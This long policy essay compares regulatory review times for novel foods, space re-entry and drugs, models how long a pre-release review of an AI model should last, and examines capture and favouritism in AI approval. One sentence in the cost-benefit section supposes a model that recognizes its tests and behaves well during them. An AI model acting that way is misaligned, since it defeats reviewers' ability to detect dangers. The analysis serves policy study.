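| The Commission checks the application | 114 days | 0 to 1,430 |
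| EFSA checks that the application is complete | 185 days | 15 to 758 |
| EFSA assesses safety | 629 days | 179 to 1,714 |
| EFSA publishes the opinion | 48 days | 26 to 107 |
| Whole process up to the opinion | 937 days | 330 to 2,314 |

The stages do not add up exactly to the total because each average covers a slightly different set of applications. The total probably understates the typical wait, since it includes only applications that had completed the process. Another 107 were still in assessment when data collection stopped, and the slowest cases are most likely to be among them. But a few very slow cases may have pulled the averages up, and neither study gives a median for the whole process that would help show whether they did.

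A large part of the delay comes from EFSA stopping the clock while it waits for applicants to provide more information. EFSA asked for more information 2.7 times on average, and applicants took about 130 days to answer each request. Waiting for these answers took up 47% of the assessment time. Yue and colleagues had information on pauses for 54 of the new foods. EFSA had stopped the clock for 51 of them, for a median total of 215 days. One application to sell house crickets had three pauses totalling 413 days.

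According to NutraIngredients (2025), EFSA objected that the study by Le Bloch and colleagues overlooked a key aspect of the process. The article then pointed to the time applicants take to answer EFSA. The objection is partly fair, because Le Bloch and colleagues work for FoodChain ID, a company that advises food businesses on regulation, and much of the wait arises because companies send incomplete evidence. But a company cannot always know what EFSA will ask for, and consumers wait just as long whoever is at fault.

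The pauses also make the official deadline look more effective than it is. EFSA exceeded its nine-month deadline in only 26% of completed cases, even though the average assessment lasted almost 21 months. Presumably, paused time does not count towards the deadline. A government that wants to know whether its regulator is fast enough should therefore publish the total time from application to decision, including pauses.

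Industry groups often compare the EU with the United States, where approvals typically take 12 months, a trade association told NutraIngredients. The comparison is misleading because some of the difference in speed comes from the United States not always requiring approval. American law lets a company decide for itself that an ingredient is generally recognized as safe and start selling it without asking the FDA.

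Of the 91 opinions that EFSA had published, 79 were favorable. Le Bloch and colleagues take this as a sign that the procedure may be excessively burdensome. But the 91 leave out applications that companies withdrew, applications that EFSA ended early, and 30 that EFSA rejected because the applicants had not followed the rule on notifying studies in advance. The procedure may also discourage companies from applying with foods that would fail. Eight of the 12 unfavorable opinions cited safety concerns. That is almost 9% of the 91 opinions, which is high enough to justify some kind of review, but the average wait of almost a year before the safety assessment begins is harder to justify. A clerk could have checked compliance with the notification rule in the first week, but the 30 rejected applicants waited about ten months to hear that they had broken it.

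### The British queue and its fast lane

Great Britain took over its own approvals when it left the EU. Sudworth (2025), in *Market Authorisations*, told the board of the Food Standards Agency (FSA) that 415 applications were in the system on 30 October 2025. They cover novel foods, animal feed and other regulated products. Completed applications had taken an average of two years and two months, excluding time the agency spent waiting for applicants.

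The agency had authorized 101 products since it took over the work, or about 21 a year. At that rate it would need roughly 20 years to clear the queue, even if nobody else applied. The average wait in completed cases is therefore much shorter than the wait facing a company at the back of the queue.

The FSA was also moving staff to prepare for an agreement under which Britain would follow EU food rules. Sudworth proposed to put safety problems first, then products in areas that ministers wanted to expand, such as meat grown from cells, and then applications that were almost finished. The remaining applications were "unlikely to progress". When an authority cannot review every application, its order of priority can matter more to a company than the legal standard.

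Cell-cultivated products already had a faster lane. In March 2025 the FSA and its Scottish counterpart began a two-year trial scheme, or regulatory sandbox, with £1.6 million from the government's science department. Companies in the scheme still cannot sell their products before approval. Instead they explain their methods to the regulators, who use what they learn to write guidance and assess applications. Vincent (2026), in *Regulatory Sandbox for Cell-Cultivated Products (CCPs)*, reported the results of its first year:

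- The agencies used to take 195 days on average to send an applicant their first request for information. The average is now 90 days.
- They have published guidance on how the law classifies these products, on allergies and nutrition, and on taste trials.
- Seven companies have used a service that lets them discuss an application with the regulators, in some cases before submitting it.
- Thirteen companies said they were confident and wished to apply in Britain, up from seven before the scheme began.

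The average fell from 195 days to 90, which is encouraging, but it covers only four applications before the scheme and three during it. One difficult application could account for much of the difference. The scheme also had dedicated staff, so it doesn't show whether closer contact with companies would speed up an authority that had no extra money.

The FSA reported in September 2025 that two applications had passed validation that June. The agencies aimed to finish the safety assessments by February 2027. They were on schedule in March 2026, when scientific advisers were drawing up questions for each applicant. Even if the scheme succeeds, the agencies expect a routine application to take about two and a half years.

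On 1 December 2026 the agencies announced that they would extend the novel foods sandbox by one year, to March 2028. *UK extends novel foods sandbox with new funding* (Grylls, 2026) reports that it will also cover precision fermentation, in which microbes make ingredients such as milk proteins. Britain will still need the expertise, because a November deal with the EU lets it keep responsibility for assessing both cultivated meat and foods made by precision fermentation. The Good Food Institute Europe, which campaigns for these foods, announced the exemption in *EU-UK reset agreement grants exemption for cultivated meat and precision fermentation* (Astley, 2026), though one of its managers told Grylls that it is temporary.

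### Eight months in orbit

Delay can be more awkward when an activity has already begun. Varda Space Industries, a Californian company that makes drugs in orbit, launched its first capsule on 12 June 2023 without a re-entry license, which the FAA did not then require before launch. The capsule grew crystals of ritonavir, an HIV drug, and the company hoped to land it in mid-July.

To land its capsule, Varda needed an FAA license, an Air Force landing site and clear airspace. By September it was aiming to land on the 5th or the 7th. According to Futurism, the Air Force refused to let it use a test range in Utah, citing "the overall safety, risk and impact analysis". On 6 September the FAA rejected the license application because Varda had not shown that it met the requirements. The company asked for reconsideration two days later but did not get its license until 14 February 2024. The capsule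 landed in Utah a week later, 254 days after launch.

Delian Asparouhov, one of Varda's founders, told SpaceNews that the failure in September was a "coordination problem amongst three different groups" that had never done this before. The FAA puts more of the blame on the company's application. Both accounts can be true, because Varda was the first company to seek a re-entry license under new rules that were supposed to simplify licensing, and it had no earlier case to copy.

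The wait seems to have done little harm to the cargo. Asparouhov said in Gizmodo's *After Months of Being Stuck in Orbit* that the crystals were as stable as table salt, but that more complex drugs might have tighter time limits. Varda had also warned that extending the mission beyond its designed length would add risk. The authority therefore had to weigh the danger of letting the capsule land against that of leaving it in orbit, where a fault might eventually have prevented a controlled landing.

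The FAA responded by changing when companies need permission. According to Payload, it announced that a re-entry vehicle may not launch until the agency has authorized its return. This doesn't shorten the review, but a company now waits while the spacecraft is on the ground and can still be fixed. The AI equivalent would be to finish the review before customers start to depend on a model. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after its launch, which disrupted their work in a way that a later launch would not have.

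Varda's first license covered a single re-entry. On 18 June 2025, after three successful landings, the FAA allowed the company to bring back capsules of the same series as often as it wants, according to AIAA's *FAA Approves Varda Space for Unlimited Reentries* (2025). Because the capsules were alike, the agency had learned enough from case-by-case review to stop judging each landing separately. A new AI model can differ much more from the one before it, so three safe releases would be weaker evidence that the fourth will be safe.

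### When a longer review pays

How long a review should last depends on what it is likely to find. Let *p* be the chance that the product has a serious flaw, *q(T)* the chance that a review lasting *T* days finds it, *H* the harm avoided if it does, and *b* the net benefit that people lose for each day they wait. The review is better than no review if

*p × q(T) × H > b × T*

The right side grows by the same amount every day, while the left side usually grows more and more slowly, because reviewers tend to find the obvious flaws first and its total can never exceed *p × H*.

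Suppose a new AI model is much better at hacking than its predecessors and has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in its safeguards. Suppose also that finding the flaw would avoid $10 billion of harm, that each day of delay costs the public $5 million, and that *q(T)* = 1 − *e*^(−*T*/20), so each extra day of review finds about 5% of the remaining flaws.

| Length of review | Chance of finding the flaw | Expected harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net gain |
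|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 39% | $197 million | $50 million | $147 million |
| 30 days | 78% | $388 million | $150 million | $238 million |
| 60 days | 95% | $475 million | $300 million | $175 million |
| 120 days | Over 99% | $499 million | $600 million | −$101 million |

The 60-day review passes the test, but it is worse than the 30-day one because the second month costs $150 million and avoids only another $87 million of expected harm. An authority should therefore also check whether each additional day of review is worth more than it costs. With these numbers, that stops being true after about 32 days, which is close to the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 only by coincidence.

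Suppose a routine update to a model already on sale has a 0.5% chance of introducing a serious flaw, catching the flaw would avoid $2 billion of harm, and delay again costs $5 million a day. Even a review certain to find the flaw would avoid only $10 million of expected harm, so it would have to take less than two days to be worthwhile. A quick comparison of test results might be done in that time, but a full review could not.

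Nobody knows the true values of *p* and *H* for a frontier model, and estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The best length of a review is less sensitive to such errors. If the harm in the first example were ten times larger, at $100 billion, the best review would last about 78 days instead of 32, because there is little left to find after the second month.

This result depends on how fast the reviewers learn. A food company that must feed rats for 90 days learns almost nothing about long-term toxicity in the first week, so a short review would be useless unless the company had already done the study. Most hacking tests, by contrast, take hours or days. If a danger appears only after months of use, even a longer review before release may never reveal it.

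The best review length also depends on the quality of the tests, and weaker tests favor a shorter review. Suppose the reviewers' tests cannot detect half of the serious flaws, perhaps because the model recognizes the tests and behaves well. The expected harm avoided then halves at every review length. A 30-day review in the first example still gains $44 million, but a 60-day review loses $62 million, and the best length falls to about 18 days. More time does not help when the tests cannot find the flaw, so improving the tests or limiting who can use the model would be better than the longer testing that people who distrust the tests often want.

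The loss per day of delay, *b*, is easy to overestimate. Customers who wait for a new model still have the old one, so they lose only the improvement. They lose nothing if the review runs while the developer is still preparing the launch. The harm avoided is also easy to overestimate, because it should exclude anything attackers could already do with another available model.

### Review times and the pace of AI

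Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had recently been rising by about 14 points a year. The table below shows how much progress would occur during different reviews at that pace. The last column uses Anthropic's 2026 average of a new version every 24 days.

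| Length of review | Based on | Progress at the frontier | Anthropic versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | The US executive order | 1.2 points | 1 |
| 120 days | The proposed space certificate | 4.6 points | 5 |
| 16 months | EFSA's nine months and the Commission's seven | 19 points | 20 |
| 937 days | The actual average up to EFSA's opinion | 36 points | 39 |

By the same measure, the 12-day preview of GPT-5.6 and the 18 days of export controls on Anthropic's models each amounted to less than one point. The index measures general ability, not danger or usefulness, so a five-point gap means different things for a hospital and a hacker. It is still useful for comparing delays, because calendar time can mislead in this field.

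A novel food that waits 937 days for approval is unchanged and may be eaten for decades, but an AI model that waited that long would be obsolete. Few developers would apply on those terms. They might instead keep their best models for internal use, where the models could still cause accidents but would bring the public little benefit. Applying the EU's actual timetable to AI would therefore come close to banning new models.

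However, a fixed delay does not slow progress by the same proportion. If every model waits 30 days while its developer works on the next one, publicly available models stay about 1.2 points behind where they would otherwise be. The developer may learn somewhat less without customer feedback, but it can keep training models during the wait.

A queue is much more damaging, because the gap then grows. Suppose developers submit 45 versions a year, about what three companies launching as often as Anthropic would produce, and the authority can review 40. After two years, ten versions are waiting. A new applicant would wait three months for its review to start, even though each review still took only 30 days. This is how the British food system can have an average approval time of two years and a backlog of 20. To avoid this, an AI authority would have to match its staff to the number of applications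 or reduce the number that need a full review.

### What deadlines do to decisions

A deadline is the obvious remedy for slow reviews, and the best evidence on its side effects comes from drug approval. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted targets for deciding most standard applications within 12 months, later cut to ten, and most priority applications within six.

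Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that the FDA's approvals began to bunch in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and checked which ones later had safety problems.

| What happened later | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
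| The drug left the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| The drug got a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If, for illustration, 2% of the drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. Because withdrawals are rare, the confidence interval is very wide, from 2.6% to 36% in this example, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

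The simplest explanation is that reviewers who are short of time give up on unanswered questions. Another is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so tend to reach the deadline, in which case the deadline itself does no harm. The comparison group counts somewhat against this second explanation, because it included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably difficult too. But a study of past decisions cannot rule it out. FDA staff also disputed some of the data in a letter to the journal. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a fuller analysis that Carpenter published with other colleagues in 2012, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

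This is a reason to design deadlines carefully rather than abandon them. Without a deadline, officials can put off a difficult decision indefinitely, and the applicant has nothing to appeal against. A regulator reviewing AI deployments could reduce the pressure at the end by agreeing the main tests with the developer before the review begins, so that a missing result is obvious in the first week. It could also be allowed one extension of fixed length if it gives written reasons. Unlimited pauses would remove the pressure too, but the EU's experience shows that they can double the length of an assessment.

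An authority should also keep checking the models it approved at the last minute. Later checks cannot undo a release of open weights, so the authority should have more time to review those releases and a stricter limit on what it can leave unanswered.

### What a late model costs and what the time can buy

Delay does particular harm when a model is good at hacking, because the same model helps people find and fix security flaws in their own software. OpenAI made this complaint about the limited launch of GPT-5.6. A bank on the list of trusted partners could use the model to check its systems, but a small hospital not on the list had to wait. The export controls on Mythos 5 were worse in this respect because they took the model away from organizations already using it for defense.

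Foreign competition makes delay more damaging. If Chinese open models are four to seven months behind at hacking, as the British tests suggest, a 30-day review of an American model would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the American lead. A 120-day review would use up more than half, perhaps nearly all. Customers would have less reason to wait for the American model, and the review would prevent less harm because attackers would soon have something similar.

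This calculation measures only the lead in models the public can use. A developer can keep building its next model during a review, so American research need not fall behind by the same amount. A month's delay could still cost a company sales, especially if the review held up its model but not a domestic rival's.

The argument for waiting is that when a new model can find thousands of security holes, software makers need time to repair them before attackers get the same model. Thirty days is short compared with the 90 that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such holes, normally gives a software maker to fix one before publishing the details. Users then have to install the repair, and hospitals and power companies are often slow to do so.

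But the wait helps only if defenders have the model, and under the US framework they get it only after the 30-day review. Unless government testers report the vulnerabilities they find, the software is as vulnerable at the end of the review as at the start. The review may improve the model's safeguards, but defenders get their head start during the open-ended stage that follows, when only partners have access.

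That stage has diminishing returns as well. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious security holes in widely used software, and its partners fix half of those remaining every 30 days. They fix 500 in the first month, 250 in the second and 125 in the third, while everyone outside the program loses about the same amount each month. At some point, a hospital still waiting for access loses more than the extra repairs are worth.

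Overlapping the two stages would remove part of the conflict. A small group of defenders could start using the model under strict controls once it had passed the first week of tests, while reviewers continued to examine the safeguards for the public version. This would be riskier than withholding the model, because a partner could leak access or misuse it. Anthropic already took this risk in April, when it gave selected organizations access to Mythos without a formal government review.

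The partners-only stage should then have an end date that officials can extend only by naming the systems that still need repair. For a model whose main danger is hacking, a limit of about 90 days would match the time software makers normally get to fix a reported flaw. The public release would also come before open models are likely to catch up, though only narrowly if the lead is four months.

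## Capture, favouritism and political control

When officials can extend a review or end it early, their decisions are worth a lot of money to AI companies. The industry could steer officials toward decisions that benefit it and harm the public. Established companies could get approval more easily than newcomers, even if nobody intends it. The government could also approve models from its allies and delay models from its critics.

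Case-by-case review makes capture, favouritism and political control more likely than a standing rule does. A city writes a building code once, in public, and the code then applies to every builder, including those the mayor dislikes. A reviewer of AI models would deal with the same few companies every month, depend on them for information and perhaps hope to work for one of them. High fixed costs also favour large companies. If a review costs an applicant $5 million in staff time, tests and legal advice, that is 0.05% of annual sales for a company with sales of $10 billion, but half for one with sales of $10 million. Discretion and secrecy make it easier for a government to favour some companies, because outsiders cannot tell whether it treated two similar models alike.

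### Stigler's theory of who wants regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". The article has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

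Stigler's theory starts from the government's power to coerce, which no company has. Established firms prefer rules that keep rivals out over cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract new companies to share them. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Trucking companies were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling. Voters tolerate such rules because each of them loses too little to make organizing worthwhile. Stigler estimated that oil import quotas cost $5 billion a year or more, about $25 per American, while the oil companies had billions at stake.

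Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Limits were stricter where railroads mostly carried freight over short distances, because trucks competed best on those routes. They were looser where many farms had trucks and where the roads were good. The results for railroads and farms suggest that organized interests shaped the rules. The result for roads could equally reflect concern for the public, since heavy trucks damage weak roads.

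If Stigler is right, the leading AI developers should want an approval system. There is some sign of this. Just Security notes that an OpenAI executive told Politico the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, and argues that leading firms could use a partnership with the government to keep competitors out. But other events of 2026 fit the theory badly. Industry leaders helped to stop a stricter executive order in May. The framework that followed exempts open models, which are the cheap substitutes that sellers of closed models should most want the government to hold back. (Stigler's example of this was butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine.)

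*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many groups outside the industry whose income AI threatens, such as teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies. Their influence could make the regulator too strict for reasons unrelated to safety.

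Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, later softened Stigler's claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still harm competition. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can afford it far more easily than small ones. A rule that protects patients can therefore keep newcomers out as a side effect.

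### How large firms can win without capture

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, took this further by asking whether large firms would still do better if no company had any political influence. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models a regulator that wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public and cannot easily reverse an approval. It watches a series of trials in which the harm observed by time *t* is

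*X(t) = μt + σz(t)*

Here *μ* is the product's true danger, *z(t)* is random noise and *σ* measures how noisy the trials are. Early results can mislead, so waiting has value. The regulator approves the product only when the benefit of approval outweighs both the estimated danger and the value of learning more.

Familiar companies get quicker decisions in this model because the regulator has less to learn about them. As a simplified example, suppose an authority gives each AI model a danger score and approves it once it is 95% sure that the score is below 10. It knows nothing about a startup, so it begins with an estimate of 6 and a standard deviation of 5. It has reviewed an established company many times, so it begins with 7 and a standard deviation of 2. Each week of testing adds one measurement with a standard deviation of 6. If the results match the initial estimates, the startup waits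 five weeks and the established company waits two, even though the established company's model has the higher danger score. Carpenter likewise finds that familiarity can help firms whose safety record is worse than average.

The first product to meet a need also has an advantage, because people without an alternative press the regulator to approve it. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60% of them. A second drug that cures 70% is better, but only 40,000 patients still need it, so it would cure 28,000, and the regulator is under less pressure to approve it quickly. Large firms benefit because they can often enter a market early, and because delays that hardly affect them can ruin a startup.

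Quicker approvals for large firms are therefore not enough to show that those firms have captured the regulator. Carpenter suggests evidence that could help separate the two explanations.

| What to examine | If a neutral regulator is learning | If large firms have captured it |
|---|---|---|
| Large and small firms with equally many past applications | The large firms' advantage shrinks or disappears | The advantage remains |
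| Firms' safety records | The record strongly affects decisions | The theory predicts no such effect |
| The advantage of the first product | It is larger where consumers are organized | It is larger where producers are organized |
| Better products due soon | The regulator is in less of a hurry to approve the current one | The theory predicts no such effect |

The first test doesn't fully separate the regulator's familiarity with a firm from capture. The number of past applications measures how much the regulator knows about the firm, but also how often its officials have met the firm's staff, which is one way capture could happen. Both explanations can also be true at once. In Carpenter's model, political influence increases the advantage of being first.

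Carpenter later edited a book on capture with the historian David Moss. Philip Wallach notes in a review that they found most claims of capture were made without a rigorous attempt to prove them.

For AI, being familiar to the regulator probably matters more than being first. In Carpenter's model, the first product's advantage shrinks when the regulator expects better ones soon, and new AI models arrive every few weeks. But CAISI had been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, while a startup would come with no record. Making the regulator more independent would not remove the startup's disadvantage, since the regulator in Carpenter's model is already neutral. Giving newcomers early advice and free use of the government's test equipment would help more.

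### An office that promotes the industry it certifies

The Office of Space Commerce is open to a simpler suspicion, because its job is to help the industry. Its proposal says that it must by law "foster the conditions for the economic growth and technological advancement" of American space companies. Its director must also try to remove legal and political obstacles to their business. The office's announcement of the pilot, *OSC Releases SCC “Call For Interest,” Launches Pilot Phase*, lists boosting investor confidence among the certificate's aims.

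Because the Office will choose its first missions and base its general requirements on them, the chosen companies could shape the rules for their competitors. For example, if the first company to repair satellites uses a robotic arm, the Office might require force sensors in the arm. A later company that docks with magnets would then have to explain why it should not need the sensors.

There are good arguments for combining promotion with approval. An authority that is blamed only for accidents tends to delay too much, as critics of the FDA complain, and a duty to promote the industry gives officials a reason to consider the harm delay does. Companies may speak more openly to officials who want them to succeed. Few people understand these missions, so two separate offices would compete for the same experts. The Office is also not the only judge of safety, because the military, the State Department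 and NASA can all object. It charges no fees, so its budget does not depend on the companies it certifies.

The argument against is that officials who must show growth will see each refusal as a failure. The other agencies are a weaker check than they seem, since they must justify each objection in writing while the Office needs no special justification to approve. A company that wants the commerce secretary's decision reconsidered has to ask the secretary. People outside government and industry, such as astronomers who might object to a satellite that reflects sunlight, have no defined part in the review. According to Payload's *Commerce Aiming to Open Novel Space Applications This Summer*, the Office's head said that industry was fully on board with the plan. Companies would also welcome a lenient process, so their support doesn't show that the plan is well designed.

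Congress has separated promoting an industry from regulating its safety before. In 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because the commission did both for nuclear power. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's main duties.

Letting one agency both promote an industry and approve its activities is tolerable for a voluntary pilot with four missions, especially while the older licenses still apply. It would be much riskier for dangerous AI models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. If Congress created an approval authority, it could put it outside the Commerce Department and let the department argue for a release in writing. The authority would then have to consider the benefits without being responsible for the industry's growth.

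### How AI companies influence policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that three features make AI especially prone to capture: rapid change, companies that know much more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Officials who recognize their ignorance ask experts for help, many of whom work for the companies.

An early study asked how this influence works in practice. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They defined capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so neither a bad policy nor heavy lobbying is enough by itself. The experts most often mentioned these channels:

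- Agenda-setting (15 interviews). Companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss, for example by presenting their own safety policies as a model for the law.
- Advocacy (13). Lobbyists meet officials in private or invite them to dinners and panels.
- Influence over academics (10), whose work then reaches policymakers.
- Information management (9). Companies withhold facts or choose which ones to share. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

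Most of the experts feared that influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought it made little sense to worry about legal barriers to entry when training a model already cost billions. Most did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The study shows what informed people worried about, but not how often each channel works. The sample was small, came partly from the researchers' own contacts, and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. There was also no approval process to influence in early 2024. Information management would probably matter more in a case-by-case review, because officials would rely on each developer's account of its model. The movement of staff between government and industry would probably matter more too. One expert compared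 AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few people with the necessary knowledge were independent of the industry.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. But a company can make that claim without changing any policy, and the claim is sometimes true. The articles also covered moments when lobbying was most visible, so the count is weak evidence of how common capture is.

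*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific theory, that companies gain control by flooding regulators with technical information. The study examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. The study therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to this kind of capture. Because it counted sources, it does not show which comments changed a rule, and it did not cover private meetings.

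The US reviews of AI models have no stage for public comment. If universities and civil society groups supply most of the research, a private review between officials and a developer leaves out their work. An authority could keep a model's details secret and still ask the public which dangers its tests should cover.

### When the government picks winners

Executive Order 14409 does not define the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model. Just Security argues that the administration could use that access to reward allies and punish enemies. Soon after the order came out, one law firm advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of becoming partners.

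The Center for American Progress imagines two abuses of case-by-case approval. Officials could secretly give the Republican Party's national committee a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The president could also hold up one company's model while approving that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. The Center argues that no public rule or disclosure requirement would prevent either abuse, though it has no evidence that either has happened.

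Officials could also demand changes to what a model tells its users, a fear shared by groups that disagree about much else. The Center worries that officials could secretly impose instructions on content as a condition of release. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that opposes mandatory licensing, warns in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that officials could use the process to press developers about lawful content. The administration's earlier order against "woke AI" gives this worry some basis.

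The treatment of Anthropic is the closest thing to a test case. The company's dispute with the Defense Department began in February, months before the export controls, and Anthropic's own tests of rival models suggest that officials singled it out. But officials had the Amazon report to act on, and they soon asked OpenAI to limit a launch too, even though OpenAI had signed a Defense Department contract during Anthropic's dispute. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

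The public evidence is not enough to determine whether the controls were a punishment. This uncertainty is harmful even if officials acted in good faith, because the next developer to receive a justified order may see it as retaliation and resist.

Some of the secrecy is justified. It protects the test questions, keeps criminals from copying the attacks that a model carried out, and keeps thieves from learning which partners have access. None of this requires officials to hide how they choose partners. De Mooy suggests that the government classify technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Officials could also describe partners by type, such as "a regional hospital network", without naming them.

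### Whether a license restrains speech

Stout compares the order with the government's attempts to control encryption in the 1990s. Those controls led to a court case about whether the government can require a license for software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The government said he needed an export license. In 1996 a federal court held that the program's source code, which people can read, was speech under the First Amendment. An appeals court later agreed about source code but did not extend the ruling to object code, the version that runs on a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding on other courts.

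Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude from this and other cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Weights are closer to object code, because people can't read ideas from a trillion numbers. They also expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help, but not to give the model speech rights.

Mark and Scher think an approval law would probably survive even if courts treated a model's release as speech, because its procedures could protect applicants well enough. A ban on publishing AI research would be harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher also stress that an agency would need a new law from Congress before it could require approval.

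The procedures the Constitution requires would depend on what the authority judged. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court quickly and prove that a film was unprotected. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it required less for permits unrelated to the content of speech. Officials must follow clear standards, and courts must be able to review their decisions.

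A license based on a model's ability to break into computers would probably fall under the lower standard, so the law could put the burden of proof on the developer and keep the model unreleased during the review. A license that depended on a model's answers about politics would face the stricter standard and probably fail. The secret US criteria would be a problem even under the lower standard, because a court cannot check a decision against criteria it cannot see.

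### Testing the safeguards

Three invented cases show what different safeguards can do. In the first, a reviewer who hopes to work for a leading developer accepts weak evidence about its model. In the second, a startup with a safe model waits three months for an approval that an established company would get in one month. In the third, an official blocks a model because its developer criticized the president.

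Requiring written reasons would make a hostile official name a danger, but the official could invent one. The requirement is more useful if it also covers approvals. The proposed space certificate requires reasons only for refusals and objections. Under the same rule for AI, a lenient reviewer could approve a model without explaining why the evidence was good enough.

**Listed grounds for refusal** would stop the official from openly citing the developer's politics. But a ground as broad as "national security" could cover almost anything, as it does in the space proposal. An AI law should name the abilities that justify a refusal and forbid officials from considering the lawful opinions in a model's output. However, a narrow list would require reviewers to approve a model even if they discovered a danger that was not on it. The law could let them impose a short emergency delay while they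 asked a court for more time.

Deadlines help the startup most, because it has the least money to survive a long wait. They also stop the hostile official from blocking a model by never deciding. They don't restrain the lenient reviewer, and may give that reviewer an excuse to accept weak evidence. De Mooy would have the model released automatically when time ran out, unless officials invoked a specific legal power to restrict it. That protects critics of the government well, but it rewards a developer that wastes the reviewers' time.

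Appeal to the courts is the best protection for a developer that has criticized the president. A judge can examine classified evidence in private and suspend an order within days, as happened in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. However, judges often defer to officials on national security, and a company that will soon need the same officials' approval may be afraid to sue. A developer can also challenge only the decisions that go against it, and there may be nobody with the right to challenge an approval that was granted too easily.

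Published decisions can help in all three cases, because outsiders can compare them. A rival or a scientist could see that the reviewer had accepted less evidence than usual, or that the startup had waited three times as long. De Mooy proposes yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. With only a handful of developers, averages would reveal little about favouritism, so the authority should also publish a summary of each decision, as EFSA does. Publication works slowly, though, and proof that a delay was unfair does little for a developer that has already lost six months of sales.

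Finally, Wei and colleagues recommend **independent funding**, along with more technical experts in government so that officials rely less on companies. Charging a fee for each application would make the authority depend on the developers it reviews, and a flat fee would hurt startups most. Annual funding from Congress would avoid both problems but let politicians cut the budget of an authority whose decisions they dislike. An annual levy on AI companies would be better if it were proportional to their sales and owed whether or not they applied for anything. If Congress fixed the budget for five years at a time, neither developers nor the president could easily cut it. The president might still be able to replace the head of the authority, which no funding rule can prevent.

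## Other ways to regulate the same releases

Suppose a Californian developer wants to release a new model next Monday. It is the first model that can regularly break into a well-defended company network without human help, and outside experts needed ten hours to get past its safeguards. The developer has annual sales of $10 billion and used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. It will keep the weights on its own servers and sell access in the United States and Europe. Case-by-case approval would prevent the launch until an authority approved it, whereas most of the alternatives would allow the launch unless someone acted to stop it.

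| Arrangement | What the developer must do by Monday | Main evidence | Who could stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Send officials a safety report | The developer's own tests | The European Commission, but probably not by Monday |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety report | The developer's own tests | No official |
| Company license | Meet the terms of its license | Inspections of the company | The licensing authority, by suspending the license |
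| White House accord | Finish its internal checks | Internal controls and outside audits | The developer's board |
| Notification with a power to object | Have notified officials weeks ago | The notice and what officials already know | Any authority entitled to object |
| Self-certification | Conclude that the model is safe | Whatever its chosen experts accept | Only the developer |

### Standing duties in Europe and California

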